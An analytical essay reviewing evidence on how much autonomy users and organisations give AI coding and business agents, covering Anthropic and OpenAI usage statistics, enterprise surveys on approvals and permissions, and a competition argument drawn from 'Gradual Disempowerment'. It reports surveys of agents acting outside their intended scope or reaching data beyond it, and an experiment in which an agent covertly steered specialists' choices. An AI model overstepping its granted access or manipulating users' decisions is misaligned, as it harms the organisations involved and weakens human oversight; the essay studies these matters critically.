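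Default settings also explain some of the rise. Claude Code asked before each action by default, and the share was low among beginners partly because some hadn't yet changed that setting.

Interruptions rose with experience too, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, because someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt to stop an action. But longer turns would also raise the interruption rate, even if people paid no more attention. If a user has a 5 per cent chance of interrupting a turn, doubling the length of the turn raises that chance to 9.75 per cent.

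Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing context or corrections. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code stops itself more often than people interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches, which accounts for 35 per cent of stops. In another 11 per cent, it asks for approval or confirmation. If people give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, these questions will offset some of the autonomy they have granted.

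Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If a session contained the same amount of work in both months, the agent did 64 per cent more work between interventions. This fits the idea that success leads to less supervision, though both changes could also come from better models or different tasks. The success rate also relies on Claude's own classification of which tasks were hard and which succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere that its engineers are in a privileged position, with early access to new tools.

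### Human involvement beyond coding products

The API records cover a wider range of agents but show only single tool calls, because Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions. In a sample of 998,481 calls, Anthropic estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

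Even if few of an agent's calls are irreversible, many of its jobs can include an irreversible call. If an agent makes 99 calls to research each complaint and one to email the customer, only 1 per cent of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes one. If each call independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible call.

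People were less involved in more complex tasks. They were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic also suspects that experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence, bring a larger share of the complex tasks.

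Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a person's message might appear only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, customers may review an agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't see, so a person may have checked some calls that seemed to have no human involvement.

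The riskiest groups of calls are hard to interpret. They included apparent thefts of data, many of which Anthropic believes were security tests, and trades, though Anthropic can't tell whether these were real. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Averages across all calls are therefore a poor guide to agents in medicine or finance, where checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

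### Who decides what to do, and who decides how

An agent's autonomy depends on who directs its work, as well as on how people check it through approvals and interruptions. For its June study, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each Claude Code session and credit each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

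These shares measure only who directed the work. A user in Manual mode may approve every command and still be credited with few execution decisions, because Claude chose the commands.

A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It averaged over 100 actions per prompt in about 2 per cent of sessions, and over 500 in about one session in 2,300. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

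Claude also did more per prompt for people who knew more about the task. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than of coding or the product. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce.

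Most of that gap comes from other differences between sessions. Anthropic found that each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9 per cent more actions per prompt, after accounting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41 per cent more actions, compared with 140 per cent before those adjustments.

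The work changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent deploying, configuring or otherwise operating software rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. A model's estimate of what the average session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27 per cent, and at that pace it would double in about 17 months. The report's main text gives the decision shares and actions per prompt only as averages for the whole seven months, so they can't show whether people handed over more decisions over time.

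The 70 per cent figure may also overstate how much people decide themselves. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty specialists in causal data analysis used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative. Four times, they chose between two defensible options, and a secret coin toss determined which one the agent argued for. They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected without its influence. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned where the arguments came from. The researchers had deliberately made the agent's preferences stronger than usual. Even so, a classifier that uses only the transcript could attribute to the user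 a decision that the agent first suggested.

### Why long-standing chat users delegate less

In data from one week in February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude.ai at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude over several rounds. They were much less likely to give an instruction and leave Claude to carry it out, which Anthropic calls "directive" use. The opposite would be expected if people generally delegated more with experience. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that automated use might be more typical of experienced users, and it says this result is evidence against that idea.

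The contrast with Claude Code is smaller than it looks because the two studies measure different things. A developer who lets Claude Code edit files without asking, but still sends it 20 rounds of corrections, would count as giving the agent more autonomy by the auto-approve measure and less by the directive measure. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt more often, which resembles how long-standing chat users keep returning to the task.

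The product also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates Claude's autonomy on a five-point scale and finds it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating the same kinds of task more fully in Claude Code. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains one human prompt. The autonomy gap was still 0.26 points when the comparison was limited to Sonnet models.

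People may also move between products. Suppose 40 of 100 long-standing chat users prefer to hand over whole tasks, and 20 of those 40 switch to Claude Code. The directive share among those who remain falls from 40 to 25 per cent, though no one's preferences have changed. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code and the API, but it didn't test whether this shift explains the difference between newer and older users. It also can't observe people who signed up long ago and then left, perhaps because they delegated too much and were disappointed.

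The overall trend in chat hasn't gone steadily in one direction. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic found automation increasingly common, with more people trusting Claude to complete entire tasks. According to a March report, by February 2026 the share of collaborative use on Claude.ai had risen slightly, and automation in the API data had fallen sharply. But a separate rating in that report showed Claude.ai users giving the AI slightly more autonomy than in November.

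### Longer requests and parallel agents in Codex

Johnston and colleagues compare three groups of Codex users: individuals on personal plans, people in organisations with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. They had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. These estimates cover only individuals, from a 0.1 per cent sample of those who let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request in a month estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. The abstract gives the increase since the start of 2026 as "nearly tenfold", which is consistent with a slightly higher share in January than in December. The data for February and March are partial.

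These figures count what people asked for. They don't show whether Codex finished the work, or how often someone checked on it.

More frequent use can by itself raise the share of users with at least one request of more than eight hours, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If one request in 1,000 would take a human more than eight hours, a person who sends 20 requests a month has a 2 per cent chance of sending at least one that long, and a person who sends 300 has a 26 per cent chance. Over the same months, the share of users with at least one request of more than an hour rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent. If long requests were spread randomly among users, the rises in the two shares would imply that each person sent about 2.8 times as many requests over an hour, but 14 times as many over eight hours. People seem to have shifted towards much longer tasks as well as using Codex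 more.

The size of that shift depends on the model's estimates of human time. Johnston and colleagues tested these estimates on 1,000 competitive programming problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That is good evidence that the model can tell a hard problem from an easy one, but the problems are self-contained, so the result is weak evidence about its estimates for a day's work in a real company. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's estimates with 34 made by staff and found that they typically differed by a factor of two to three. If OpenAI's model overestimates by that much, many of its eight-hour tasks would take a person three or four hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

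The other measures cover all three groups. A skill is a shareable set of instructions, sometimes with software attached, that saves users from explaining a task again. The share of all active Codex users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4 per cent on 1 March 2026 to 26.6 per cent on 11 June.

| Measure, spring 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex users who used a skill in the week to 11 June | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
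| Codex users who never ran agents in parallel that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Growth in daily runtime at the 99th percentile | about 50% | about 25% | nearly 88% |
| Codex's share of text output from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

Nearly 29 per cent of OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at once at some point that week. On 11 June, the median employee who used Codex ran it for a total of 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Runtime is the total for all of a person's agents, so it can rise when someone starts more of them, even if each agent still stops for a check as often as before.

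### Could people safely let agents do more?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It gives three main reasons. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already do more. Its own staff intervened less while getting better results. And METR's 50 per cent time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, was far longer than almost all turns.

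The comparison with METR is the weakest of these, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR's time horizons are measured by how long tasks take a person. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, it completes a five-hour task in half an hour, well within a 42-minute turn. A 50 per cent chance of success is also a low standard for letting an agent work alone. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person about four minutes.

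Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, responded to the headline about longer turns by citing the stable median turn length. The median could be stable because people are holding capable agents back, so it doesn't disprove the overhang. But it could also be stable because most people only have short tasks for agents, such as renaming a variable, which don't call for more autonomy.

Turn length could grow smoothly even if better models caused all the growth, because people may test a new model on small tasks first and move on to bigger ones over several weeks.

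Better evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's staff with its customers. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. But OpenAI's staff are far more likely than its customers to run several agents at once. In OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output also rose from roughly 20 to 75 per cent within a month in spring 2026, during a company effort that included training sessions.

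Many customers could therefore probably use agents more than they do, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are too cautious. OpenAI's staff can use agents without limit at their employer's expense, while a customer may run one agent instead of five to save money. The staff also know the product unusually well. None of these records shows how often a less closely supervised agent would have caused harm in a customer's systems, which someone deciding whether to loosen the controls needs to know.

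### Testing the records for compounding

If each of these measures had grown exponentially between its first and last reading, their growth rates would have been very different.

| Measure | Change | Period | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex users with a request over eight hours | 2.1% to 25.6% | Dec 2025 to May 2026 | 1.4 months |
| Codex users who used a skill | 5.4% to 26.6% | March to June 2026 | 1.5 months |
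| Daily Codex runtime of OpenAI's heaviest users | up 88% | April to June 2026 | 2.3 months |
| Claude Code's 99.9th-percentile turn | 25 to 45 minutes | Sept 2025 to Jan 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Codex users with a request over one hour | 35.4% to 70.2% | Dec 2025 to May 2026 | 5.1 months |
| Claude Code's median turn | about 45 seconds throughout | late 2025 to early 2026 | none |

The two fastest measures can't have kept up that pace because both are shares of users, and at those rates the first would have passed 100 per cent in August 2026 and the second in early September. The longest turns could have kept doubling, but they had stopped growing by mid-January. The remaining measure, the runtime of OpenAI's heaviest users, covers only two months of work at a company that builds the product and encourages its staff to use it.

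A stronger test compares heavy and light users, whose use should grow by the same percentage if autonomy compounds at a common rate. At OpenAI, the heaviest users added the most hours of runtime, but runtime grew by a larger percentage among lighter users, which suggests that growth slows as use increases. However, the usage percentiles may not contain the same people each month, and late starters catching up would produce the same pattern.

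Differences between firms, however, are consistent with compounding. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) ranks business customers each month by how much text the company's products generate per active user. In January, firms in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as much as typical firms, and by June they generated 8.3 times as much. If both groups had grown at the same percentage rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2.6. Each week, 21 per cent of active users at the leading firms used add-ons that connect agents to company data and tools, compared with 9 per cent at typical firms. One would expect these differences if agents became more useful with each added tool and firms responded by delegating more.

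However, the gap could also widen just because Codex spread unevenly among firms. In June, about 17 per cent of the people in organisations who used either product used Codex, which produced 63 per cent of the two products' combined output. If nearly all of them also used ChatGPT, Codex generated about ten times as much text per user as ChatGPT did. A firm where everyone used both would then generate 11 times as much per person as one where everyone used only ChatGPT, even if all Codex users delegated equally. The top tenth may also contain different firms each month.

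Between February and June, the number of people using Codex each week in business customers' legal departments grew 108-fold, compared with fivefold in engineering. This growth increases the total amount of work agents do, but it doesn't show that any lawyer checks an agent less often than before.

Anthropic matched survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude and found that those who delegated more whole tasks to Claude believed AI could do a larger share of their work. Delegating may have taught them what Claude can do, which could lead them to delegate more. Or they may have delegated because they already believed AI could do much of their work. Anthropic mentions both explanations, but its survey can't show which is right.

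### What the companies count and what they leave out

These figures often leave out the most independent agents. In its June study, Anthropic excluded Claude Code sessions that run a single prompt without further conversation, many of them in automated pipelines. Anthropic says such non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also left batch scripts out of their runtime figures. If companies are moving routine work into pipelines that nobody watches, both studies would underestimate how fast autonomy is growing.

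The choice of statistic can also exaggerate growth. "At least one request over eight hours" rises faster than the average length of a request would, and a figure for one turn in a thousand looks more dramatic than a median that hasn't changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents and gain when customers use them more. The Codex paper lists OpenAI as an affiliation for all six authors, including two university researchers who worked on it as paid contractors. Anthropic uses its February results to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Such rules would also make its product less convenient.

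The numbers may still be right. Anthropic published the stable median alongside the headline figure, and its March report contradicted its earlier hypothesis. But outsiders can rarely check such results or use the same records to study different questions. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data and that their published analyses often address questions the companies chose themselves. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies, though Anthropic collected the data for them.

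Customers who use agents can also supply records. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code logs with GitHub activity and measures the time between human inputs, much as Anthropic does. The dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can see a second company's analysis but not the underlying records. But linking an agent's turns to the work that follows could help show whether code from a long unsupervised run survives review, which can't be determined from turn length or approval rates.

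## What organisations report about the authority they give agents

AI companies can log what their agents do, but they can't see most of the rules customers set around them, such as who must approve a change to a live system. Researchers mostly ask managers about those rules. Some ask about adoption (whether an organisation uses agents), some about permission (what the agents may change) and some about unsupervised action (whether agents act before anyone approves). An organisation can use agents widely without letting them act unsupervised. For example, a bank's agents might prepare thousands of payments a day, with a clerk approving each one before it is sent.

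A single survey question can cover very different levels of authority. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, found that 99 per cent of organisations use agents for autonomous or semi-autonomous actions in software development, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). Nearly three-quarters let agents modify code, release settings or live systems. The first figure may include agents that stop for approval at every step, and the second does not separate agents that can only edit draft code from those that can change a bank's website while customers are using it.

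### How much managers know

Managers' survey answers reflect what they believe is deployed, which may be inaccurate. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 14 per cent of all respondents said AI could act independently in their security operations, compared with 18 per cent of executives. Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate what their organisations have deployed.

Respondents are also less likely to report oversight of AI when the question is more specific. Illumio, which sells software that limits what systems on a network can reach, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84 per cent said they could see how AI gets access to their data and systems, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 1,500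 IT professionals. According to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026), 85 per cent said every agent and AI workflow in their IT organisation had a named owner, while 42 per cent said this accountability held up in practice.

Managers could understate or overstate the authority their agents have. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 43 per cent of organisations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval in the past year, so managers elsewhere may be undercounting. Managers may also exaggerate. The consultancy Avanade surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers in 2026, including 230 in Brazil. Nearly 80 per cent of the Brazilians said their company presents itself as more advanced in AI than it is, according to *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. People who help maintain that image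 may also overstate their company's progress when answering a survey.

### Surveys that repeat their questions

The best survey evidence of change comes from repeated questions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, describes a survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 per cent the previous summer. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22 per cent.

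The rise at large organisations is probably real. If the 595 respondents from them were a random sample, the margin of error for the 2026 figure would be about 4 percentage points either way, much less than the 13-point increase. McKinsey also says, in a footnote to its findings on jobs, that the answers of the 552 people who responded in both years matched those of the full sample. If the share grew exponentially between the two surveys, its doubling time was about 18 months.

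McKinsey asked how extensively organisations use agents, which it defined as systems that can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. This measures adoption, so a company that moves an agent from one team to ten and keeps every approval in place has gone from piloting to scaling without giving the agent any more autonomy.

The survey also bears on whether success earns agents more authority. In 2026, 37 per cent of respondents said AI had made at least some contribution to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of profit), compared with 39 per cent in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Large organisations expanded their use of agents in a year when this share did not rise. They may have been responding to smaller successes, since 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

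Organisations that profit most from AI report using more agents. McKinsey counts 92 respondents as "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5 per cent of EBIT and describe its value as significant. They were 2.7 times as likely as others to report scaling agents other than coding agents. Success may have led them to delegate more, or good management may explain both their success and their use of agents. They were also more likely to have defined when a person has to check a model's output, so an organisation can use agents more widely while planning its human checks more carefully.

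JumpCloud, which sells software for managing the access of people and agents, asked more directly about permission. In its *New Study* (2026), the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40 to 25 per cent in six months, while the share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11 to 26 per cent. This rise implies a doubling time of just under five months, much shorter than McKinsey's figure for adoption.

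JumpCloud's announcement gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. Over the same six months, the share of IT leaders who called their organisation mature in its use of AI fell from 40 to 23 per cent. Organisations don't usually lose experience that quickly, so either people began to judge their organisations more harshly or a different mix of people answered. A different mix could also have produced the apparent jump in autonomy. The announcement's headline, that most organisations have abandoned human oversight of AI, overstates the figures, because an organisation may have other human checks even if it doesn't require review before every high-risk action.

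In a third pair of surveys, the reported share of AI projects that had reached full enterprise-wide deployment fell over a year. Riverbed (2025), a survey of 1,200 people by a company that sells tools for monitoring IT systems, put it at 12 per cent. A year later it was 9 per cent, according to ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*. The number of deployed projects may still have grown if companies had more projects overall. For example, if they had fully deployed 12 of 100 projects in the first year and 18 of 200 in the second, the share would have fallen from 12 to 9 per cent while the number deployed rose by half.

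### Approvals that disappeared within a year

In an Illumio survey published in October 2026, 70 per cent of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

The answers to this question about authority suggest that organisations commonly loosen their approval rules. They don't show how much authority changed, because an organisation may have answered yes after dropping a single rule. Suppose every organisation has ten approval rules and an 11 per cent chance of dropping each one, independently of the others. About 69 per cent of organisations would drop at least one rule, though 89 per cent of all the rules would still be in force. The answers also don't distinguish an organisation that stopped requiring approval for server restarts from one that stopped requiring it for payments.

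The question also covers only the removal of approvals, so an organisation that dropped one and added three would still answer yes. To measure the net change, Illumio would have had to ask which actions need approval now that didn't a year ago.

Far fewer organisations would give up checking for more serious work. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system unchecked. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara thinks permissions nevertheless tend to stay broad, because organisations find it hard to say in advance what a new agent needs and plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". If so, agents would gain authority and rarely lose it, but this is his explanation, and the survey didn't track permissions over time.

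### Why the answers run from 10 to 89 per cent

Survey results on how often AI acts alone seem to conflict, sometimes even within one survey. In *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking*, Nispel of Extreme Networks, which sells networking equipment, reports that 89 per cent of leaders would trust agents to take specific, narrow actions on a computer network without human oversight, but only 10 per cent would allow fully autonomous decision-making. Both figures make sense if most leaders would let an agent redirect traffic around a broken link but not decide how to rebuild the network.

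Riverbed's 2026 survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, had similar results. Ninety per cent of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 per cent hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Most want AI to propose actions and people to oversee the important decisions. Many of these "autonomous" operations would be at or below L4, the level on Feng and colleagues' scale at which a person approves consequential actions.

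Avanade's headline survey result combines two answers. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that, in each of five categories of AI, more than half of respondents said the systems their teams use can either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. For generative AI the total was 54 per cent. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that 19 per cent gave the stronger answer, saying generative AI completes defined processes from beginning to end without routine approval. If both articles refer to the same category, the other 35 per cent described systems that act within set rules. A further 29 per cent said their organisations require explicit approval before generative AI acts.

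One of Avanade's five categories was robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. It scored 56 per cent. Because this software makes almost no choices, its score is weak evidence of how far managers trust agents.

Two more surveys use the strictest wording for autonomy. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) found that 15 per cent of 360 IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. The monitoring company Dynatrace (2026) surveyed 919 leaders responsible for agents and found that 13 per cent used fully autonomous agents.

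| What respondents said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust agents with specific, narrow network actions unsupervised | 89% | Extreme Networks |
| Let AI do things that needed approval a year earlier | 70% | Illumio |
| Generative AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | 54% | Avanade |
| AI isolates risky devices by itself | 50% | Ivanti |
| Allow full autonomy without human review | 26% | JumpCloud |
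| Generative AI finishes defined processes without routine approval | 19% | Avanade |
| Considering, piloting or deploying agents with no human oversight | 15% | Gartner |
| AI can act independently in security operations | 14% | Darktrace |
| Use fully autonomous agents | 13% | Dynatrace |
| Would allow fully autonomous decision-making on networks | 10% | Extreme Networks |

More people let AI act alone when the action is narrower. Ivanti asked about particular actions, while Darktrace asked respondents to place their whole security operation at one level. Their results seem to disagree most sharply, because isolating a risky device is a standard security response. However, someone whose AI isolates infected laptops by itself but needs approval for everything else could say yes to Ivanti and still tell Darktrace that AI acts with human approval, as 70 per cent of Darktrace's respondents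 did. Over half of Ivanti's respondents (55 per cent) also said they would never rely on AI without human review for high-severity incidents.

The results also depend on which companies and countries are surveyed. Avanade included only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and McKinsey found that large organisations scale agents far more often than small ones. In Avanade's survey, 28 per cent of Indian respondents said generative AI finishes processes without routine approval, compared with an average of 19 per cent.

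The difference between Gartner's 15 per cent from 2025 and JumpCloud's 26 per cent from 2026 is not a reliable measure of growth, because Gartner's figure includes people who were only considering such agents. A repeat of Gartner's question might have shown a larger rise, a smaller one or none.

### Agents outside their intended limits

Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. In 65 per cent of their organisations, an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 35.6 per cent caught a near-miss before it did material harm, and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 29.2 per cent suffered measurable harm. Both are almost certainly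 shares of all respondents, because they add up to 64.8 per cent, so about 59 organisations suffered measurable harm. IT Brew instead describes the 29.2 per cent as a share "of those companies" whose agents exceeded their scope, which would be about 38 organisations.

Other companies asked about similar problems and got very different figures.

| Sponsor | What it sells | What respondents reported | Share |
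|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | Limits on what systems can reach | An agent connected to a system without security approval | about 25% |
| Cequence | Protection for applications and agents | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Delinea | Control of access to systems | An AI tool or agent reached sensitive data beyond its scope | 87% |
| Rubrik | Data protection and recovery | A disruptive incident involving an agent | 98% |

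Part of this range comes from differences in whom the surveys sampled and what they counted. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), supported by Rubrik, covers more than 800 decision-makers whose organisations all run agents in live systems. Cequence's sample includes organisations that were only evaluating agents. Delinea (2026) counted AI tools as well as agents, so a chatbot that read the wrong file would be included.

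The sponsors probably influence these surveys most through what they choose to ask. The answers may all be honest, but each survey reveals a shortage of something its sponsor sells, and none of the sponsors would profit from asking about unnecessary approval prompts. In Rubrik's survey, just 30 per cent of organisations had robust, fully tested ways to undo what agents do. In Delinea's, only about half checked AI access against policy in real time, and in Cequence's, 34 per cent checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted an action.

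The answers about confidence are more informative because the same people also described their own practice. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94 per cent of respondents are confident that their agents have no more access than they need, but only 33 per cent give agents the minimum access a task requires. IT Brew reports that only 48.5 per cent are very confident. That is still more than the 33 per cent who limit access, so some very confident leaders don't take the step that would justify their confidence.

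The Enterprise Management Associates report argues that excess access directly causes the 65 per cent incident rate. Testing this would require comparing incidents at the 66 or so organisations that grant minimum access with incidents at the other 136. Even that comparison could mislead, because organisations that restrict access may also watch their agents more closely and so notice more incidents.

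Some agents keep their authority after organisations stop using them. According to Cequence, organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31 per cent of their agent pilots, and many of those agents still had live credentials, though Cequence doesn't say how many. An abandoned agent with live credentials has authority but no autonomy, because it isn't doing anything. However, anyone who steals the credentials can use them.

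The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals and found in January 2026 that most say agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a person or another system, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* Thirty-one per cent of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity. A manager in one of these organisations could truthfully report that nobody had granted an agent new authority, even though the agent had all of its user's access.

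### Agents at work in real organisations

People who build and run agents report tighter limits on autonomy than headlines suggest. In the survey by Pan and colleagues (2025), which Stein cited, most deployers had agents stop for a person, typically within ten steps. Respondents to a Dynatrace survey, published a month later, said that people verify 69 per cent of the decisions agents make. About half of their agent projects were still proofs of concept or pilots.

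A share of decisions measures autonomy more directly than a share of organisations, but it is still an estimate by leaders who don't see every decision. It also gives all decisions equal weight. If an agent sorts support messages and pays refunds, and people verify 69 of its 100 decisions, the verification rate is 69 per cent whether the 31 unchecked decisions are sorted messages or refunds. The company takes much more risk if they are refunds.

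These results are consistent with Illumio's. An organisation that raised an agent's limit from five steps to ten would be among both the 70 per cent that gave up an approval and those that make agents stop within ten steps. The surveys by Pan and colleagues and by Dynatrace are also most of a year older than Illumio's, so limits may have loosened since. Nobody seems to have asked the same organisations twice about steps or verified decisions.

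### The argument from competition

Low trust might not keep authority narrow if organisations feel they can't afford to hold back. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push companies and governments to replace human work and judgement with AI, because those that refuse will lose ground to those that don't. Their concern is human influence over society as a whole, but the reasoning also applies to approvals inside a company:

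1. A company that checks its agents less can work faster or more cheaply.
2. It takes customers from rivals that check more.
3. Those rivals have to drop checks too, or shrink.
4. Therefore authority spreads, even if nobody trusts the agents.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Two companies each make a profit of 100 while both check their agents' work. A company that drops its checks while the other keeps them takes 20 from its rival, but expects to lose 8 to mistakes. One company's profit is then:

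| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps checks | 100 | 80 |
| Company drops checks | 112 | 92 |

The company earns 12 more by dropping its checks, whatever the rival does. Both therefore drop them and end up with 92 each, less than if neither had. Their managers may be right to distrust the agents, since they expect to lose 8 to mistakes.

The result depends on the size of that loss. If the company expected to lose 25 to mistakes instead of 8, it would earn 95 if only it dropped its checks and 75 if both companies did. It would then do better to keep its checks, whether or not the other did. Competition therefore leads companies to give agents more authority only where the customers gained are worth more than the expected damage.

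Competition alone also doesn't make authority compound. Once both companies have dropped a check, neither has an advantage until one of them drops another. If each round is worth the same 20, authority grows in equal steps. Companies will probably drop the safest checks first, so the expected damage rises each round until it exceeds 20 and the process stops. Authority would keep growing if agents became reliable fast enough to offset this, but then better agents would be driving the growth along with competition.

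Several surveys are consistent with organisations granting AI authority without much trust in it. Kyndryl, which sells IT services, surveyed 1,100 business and technology leaders. CIO Dive reports that only a quarter completely trust their AI systems, but two-thirds have given AI autonomous read and write access to core systems. If both figures cover the same people, at least 42 per cent gave that access without complete trust. This is weaker evidence of low trust than it sounds, because few sensible managers completely trust any software or their staff.

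Confidence has also fallen while use has grown. The engineering consultancy Akkodis surveyed 500 chief technology officers for *CTO Confidence in Scaling AI Falls for Third Straight Year* (2026) and found that 48 per cent were confident about scaling AI, down from 82 per cent in 2024. McKinsey found that large organisations were scaling more agents over part of that period. The two findings are compatible because the officers were judging whether their organisation could manage the expansion, and people often find a project harder once they have started it.

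There is less evidence that competition is the cause. Economist Enterprise reports that 90 per cent of leaders are deploying agents faster than their security teams can evaluate or govern them, and blames competitive pressure. Its announcement doesn't include the number of respondents who gave that reason. This could also happen because a security team is too small or a department bought an agent without telling anyone.

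In Avanade's survey, 87 per cent said AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive. But 91 per cent of that group also said their approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needs to be more effective. Only 26 per cent of respondents ranked deploying AI as quickly as possible among their highest priorities, compared with 45 per cent for governance, access controls and responsible use. Managers evidently feel hurried, but many want faster decisions about an agent's permissions, not necessarily wider permissions.

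In a Palo Alto Networks survey, 39 per cent of organisations said that pressure to release software quickly gets in the way of fixing security problems before release. This is the best example of pressure overriding caution, because respondents described a trade-off they had actually faced. However, that pressure existed long before AI agents, and the question was about fixing flaws rather than approving what agents do.

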